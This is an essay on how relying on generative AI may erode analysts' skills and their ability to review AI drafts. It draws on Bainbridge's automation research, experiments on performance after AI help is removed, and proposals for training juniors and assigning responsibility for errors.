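Struggling to write a sentence can warn analysts that they don't understand the point. For example, a person who can't explain why fourteen ships indicate an invasion may realise that they don't know, whereas a language model will write an explanation anyway.

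The knowledge also carries over to later work. An analyst who wrote about Port Sel last September would probably remember the annual exercise, while someone who only approved that report might not. Similarly, people in the water pollution experiment remembered fewer documents when they had AI from the start.

Reviewers have advantages too. They haven't spent weeks on a favourite theory, and a senior reviewer may have written dozens of similar reports. The change therefore matters most for juniors who start reviewing before they have written much themselves.

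The Cipher Brief proposes that analysts use AI to record each step of their work, and that agencies deliver a searchable log of those steps instead of a polished summary. A reviewer could then see whether the analyst had considered an exercise. But the reviewer would need time to read the log, and the log would be less helpful if AI had done the reasoning as well as the recording.

### Bainbridge on automated plants

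The worry that automation removes the practice people need long predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and people took over when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

Taking over is harder than running the plant on a normal day, because by then something is usually wrong. The operator needs more skill than average but has had less practice. Bainbridge points out that physical skills fade without use and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience.

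The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge described a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of supervisors would not have. The same could happen with analysts. A supervisor who spent ten years writing company reports may review AI drafts well, but the supervisor's successor may never have written a report.

Operators also needed to know the plant's current state, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A reviewer who first sees a draft 20 minutes before the deadline is like an operator who has to take over immediately.

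Bainbridge saw a further problem with asking a person to supervise a computer that does the job better than they can. The person can't recheck every decision, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This concern applies well to a risk score that nobody can recompute, but less well to a summary of forty reports, because the reviewer can open the reports and usually has more than a few seconds to respond.

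Bainbridge based the argument in *Ironies of Automation* on earlier studies and did not test it in an experiment, but it has held up well. A 2012 review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### What knowledge workers report about their thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it, and answered questions about when they thought critically and how much effort that took.

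According to TLDR Responsible AI's summary of *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, workers' effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting AI's answers into their work, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. For an analyst, this would mean spending fewer mornings reading company accounts and more checking a draft against them.

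People who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own skills reported more, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). If self-confidence encourages people to question AI, juniors who have never written a report may question it less. But the survey can't show whether confidence caused these differences. People may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought, although Lee and colleagues took differences between tasks and users into account.

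The survey also relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, which were unreliable in the pollution experiment. Shaw and Nave provide better evidence for the link because they recorded what people did when solving puzzles. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often.

### Experiments on working without AI afterwards

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI help affects later work by taking the AI away and seeing how people did alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports their three experiments with 1,222 members of the US public.

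In the first two experiments, people solved 11 or 12 fraction problems. Half or slightly more of them could use a chatbot, GPT-5, which already had the correct solution to every problem. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The third experiment used practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with five questions before the final three. People could skip any problem.

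These are the results for the final three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or did too badly on the early problems:

| | People | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
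| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To stay in the analysis, people had to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, and those with the chatbot could do that by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, which removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

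About half of each gap consists of extra skipped problems. In the second experiment, for example, people who had used AI skipped 3 percentage points more of the problems and got another 3 points more wrong. Some would have failed the problems they skipped anyway, so this doesn't prove that giving up caused half of the loss. They also lost no money by skipping, since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

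How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. The 37 people who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89%. People chose how to use it, so the more capable or motivated may have asked for fewer answers. All the groups did about equally well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems, so it was a weak measure of ability.

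*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When asking a simulated AI for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their later skill was more closely linked to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked. An analyst might therefore lose little skill by asking AI twenty small questions, and more by asking for one complete draft.

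### How close the experiments are to analysis

Reading questions resemble part of an analyst's job, because comparing a claim with a passage also depends on careful reading. Fractions and logic puzzles resemble the job less, because they have one right answer and no conflicting sources.

Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after they had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed or out of practice for a few minutes without having lost any skill. The experiments can't show whether the effect would grow or disappear over two years.

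The researchers also measured how well people worked alone, not how well they found AI's mistakes. Nobody in these experiments had to review a wrong answer. The results make it plausible that people who rely on AI become worse reviewers. A direct test would have one group write reports for several months while another approves AI drafts, then give both groups the same draft with planted errors to review.

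One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to feel that ordinary work takes too long. If this applies to review, an analyst used to instant answers might give up on a claim that takes forty minutes to check, even if the conclusion depends on it.

### Evidence of lost skill in real jobs

The best-known workplace evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI. In procedures done without AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward.

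The study has serious weaknesses. It covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths they have. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the study a contested first signal and notes that much of the evidence on earlier technologies points the other way.

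In finance, analysts' forecasts got worse during Italy's ChatGPT ban, more likely because they had lost a useful tool than because they had lost skill. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months when the ban began, which left little time for their skills to decline.

Records of how people use AI can't settle the question either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses data from more than four million conversations with Anthropic's AI models. People worked with the AI in about 57% of the use and handed the task over in the other 43%. Skilled professionals were heavy users, and experience seemed to help them get more from it. But they already had their skills, so we can learn little from the data about how the next generation will acquire theirs.

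The same problem affects any organisation that judges AI review by how well its current staff do it. If they catch 80% of planted errors, that may be because they spent years writing analysis before AI arrived, just as Bainbridge's operators developed their skill through manual control.

### The dispute over the analyst's future role

Optimists expect AI to take over routine work and leave analysts more time for harder questions. In an article from before 2020, Deloitte predicted that AI would "supercharge" analysts' ability to get value from information, because it could label images and sort huge amounts of data. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project of the US Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), also expects AI to improve analysis. It calls for recruiting highly trained people and training existing staff,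 and suggests that the US and Australia share what they learn about managing teams of people and machines.

AI can save time, but that time doesn't always go to harder questions. The software company used the time to produce more code, and FactSet's tool seems to have given analysts more sources but not better forecasts. To get the benefit optimists expect, a manager would have to reserve the time for harder questions instead of filling it with more reports.

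Others want to redesign the job. In September 2026 the CIA's journal published several articles on the subject. *AI and Expertise*, by William Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst), describes analysis as delegated work. Policymakers can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe the world and make sense of it for them. On this view, an analyst who asks AI for a draft is delegating part of that work in turn. The analyst still owes the policymaker a defensible answer, and so needs to know which parts of the work AI does reliably.

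*Software-Defined Intelligence*, by former CIA senior analyst Schlickenmaier, argues for a more radical change to how agencies work, with new investments and policies, and warns that they could otherwise become obsolete before they notice. Schlickenmaier's earlier *Agile Analysis* (2023) pointed out that private companies now sell satellite images and can intercept signals from space, and urged agencies to borrow methods from start-ups. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* also raises the problem of competition, since agencies supply a shrinking share of the information that reaches decision-makers. It recommends keeping the core principles of tradecraft while modernising how analysts apply them.

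Competition is a good reason to work faster, but working faster can leave less time for review. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), from the same CIA journal, proposes replacing the traditional steps with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. At present, a supervisor has to review a draft before it goes out. A continuous system would need some other point at which a person can stop a wrong claim.

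Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried about speed. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, also from September 2026, Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. The damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. If Edmondson is right, an agency could have a low rate of escaped errors and still be losing the ability to notice when its whole picture of a country is out of date.

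Pfaff fears that juniors will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to think analytically. AI may also push analysts towards the same mainstream interpretations. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) similarly argue that military commanders develop intuition through practice, and that shared models reduce the variety of views that would help people notice what the models miss.

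Analysts who rely on the same AI model could be more likely to all miss the same fact. Suppose three analysts each have a 30% chance of overlooking the annual exercise at Port Sel. If they work independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all rely on one AI summary that has a 30% chance of omitting the exercise, that chance rises to nearly 30%.

This explains the risk but doesn't show how common it is. Analysts already shared sources, training and assumptions before AI, and an AI tool can suggest an explanation that none of them had considered. Neither Pfaff nor Brittain-Hale and Soldaat measured whether views have converged.

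The two camps agree on more than it seems. Someone can use AI to sort ten thousand documents and still write the main judgement alone. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and concluded that designers of AI tools should consider how analysts gain expertise, so that the tools don't interfere with it. The camps disagree mostly about whether organisations will protect that learning when they are busy.

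### How juniors can learn to review

Defense One reports that the CIA's planned AI co-workers will help with basic tasks. Junior analysts have traditionally learned from doing those tasks. A junior who summarises field reports for a year learns which sources exaggerate, and one who builds a company's financial model by hand learns where its accounts are confusing.

Juniors can still delegate some work to AI. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a survey of PhD researchers about delegating tasks to AI, suggests that learning may depend on which parts of a task the person keeps. For example, AI can comment on a student's argument or replace the thinking that produces it. The survey measured how comfortable researchers were with delegation, not what they learned, so this is only a suggestion. But it is consistent with the fraction experiment, in which people who asked for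 hints later did better than people who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of high school students who did worse on their own after practising mathematics with GPT-4. The harm was smaller with a version designed to act as a tutor.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Analysts could do both. A junior could write every fifth report without AI and then compare it with an AI draft from the same sources. For simulator practice, old cases work well because somebody already knows the answer:

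- In intelligence, a junior assesses a past event from the reports available at the time and compares the result with the experts' answers, much as the German soldiers did with the attack on Khan Shaykhun.
- In finance, a junior forecasts an earlier year's earnings and then looks up what the company reported.
- In research, a trainee extracts data from papers that two experienced people have already extracted and agreed on.

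Having juniors write some reports by hand takes a modest amount of extra time. In the earlier example, an 80-claim report takes 480 minutes to write by hand, or 330 with AI if someone checks every claim. A junior who writes ten of their fifty reports a year by hand therefore spends an extra 25 hours. If the team normally checks only half the claims, the AI version takes 170 minutes, and the extra time rises to about 52 hours.

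Nobody has shown that having juniors write some reports themselves would make them better reviewers. Ten reports a year may be too little practice, and juniors may not try hard if they know an exercise doesn't matter. But an organisation could test this at little expense by planting errors in drafts and checking whether juniors who write some reports catch more of them than juniors who don't.

### Who answers for an error

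The existing rules nearly always hold a person or firm responsible, even when AI introduced the errors, as it did in Deloitte's report.

Naming one person is useful because readers need someone to question. According to SC Media, an evaluator could ask the human author which source supports a judgement and why a competing explanation failed. Reviewers should be able to answer the same questions before they accept a draft, and should send it back if they can't.

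It is less clear how much blame the reviewer deserves. Bainbridge described a monitoring job that was "very boring but very responsible" and gave the worker no chance to gain the skills the responsibility required. Holding someone responsible under those conditions won't improve their work.

Suppose the retailer's profit figure from the wrong year reaches a client. If the reviewer had four minutes to check the claim but never opened the accounts, the mistake was the reviewer's. If the manager had assigned two reports in the time for one, the manager had in effect decided that half of the claims would go unchecked. If someone ran the report through AI for formatting after the review, as Deloitte did, that person should have arranged another check. The client can reasonably blame the firm in every case, but to prevent the next error, the firm needs to know which of these happened. It can find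 out only if it keeps a record of who checked which claims, when, and how much time they had.

### Reviewing as skilled work

Reviewers differ greatly in what they catch, as the studies of radiologists showed, and this is good evidence that the work takes skill. For the 80-claim report with four errors, replacing a reviewer who catches 70% of errors with one who catches 85% would halve the expected number of missed errors, from 1.2 to 0.6.

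Organisations can easily overlook this change in the job. If promotion depends on how many reports an analyst produces, AI makes that number easy to raise, and an analyst who spends a day finding a wrong profit figure looks unproductive. Bainbridge noted that a worker's skill is a large part of their status. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch back to manual control. Analysts who see review as a demotion may likewise rewrite good drafts to feel that the work is theirs.

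The catch rate on planted errors is too imprecise to rank individual analysts for promotion. A manager would need to test two analysts on about 120 errors each to have an 80% chance of showing that one who catches 85% is better than one who catches 70%. At five errors a month, that takes two years. The rate is more useful for assessing a whole team. To assess an individual, a senior colleague could read a sample of the analyst's reviews, just as promotion panels read samples of analysts' writing, and judge whether the analyst chose the right claims to check and found the problems that mattered.

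Staffing plans should also count review as work. A team that uses AI to write twice as many reports needs twice as much review time if it still wants to check every claim.

Better AI would make fewer errors but might increase the need for training. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might require the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise. An analyst who sees one wrong claim a month has little chance to learn what wrong claims look like.
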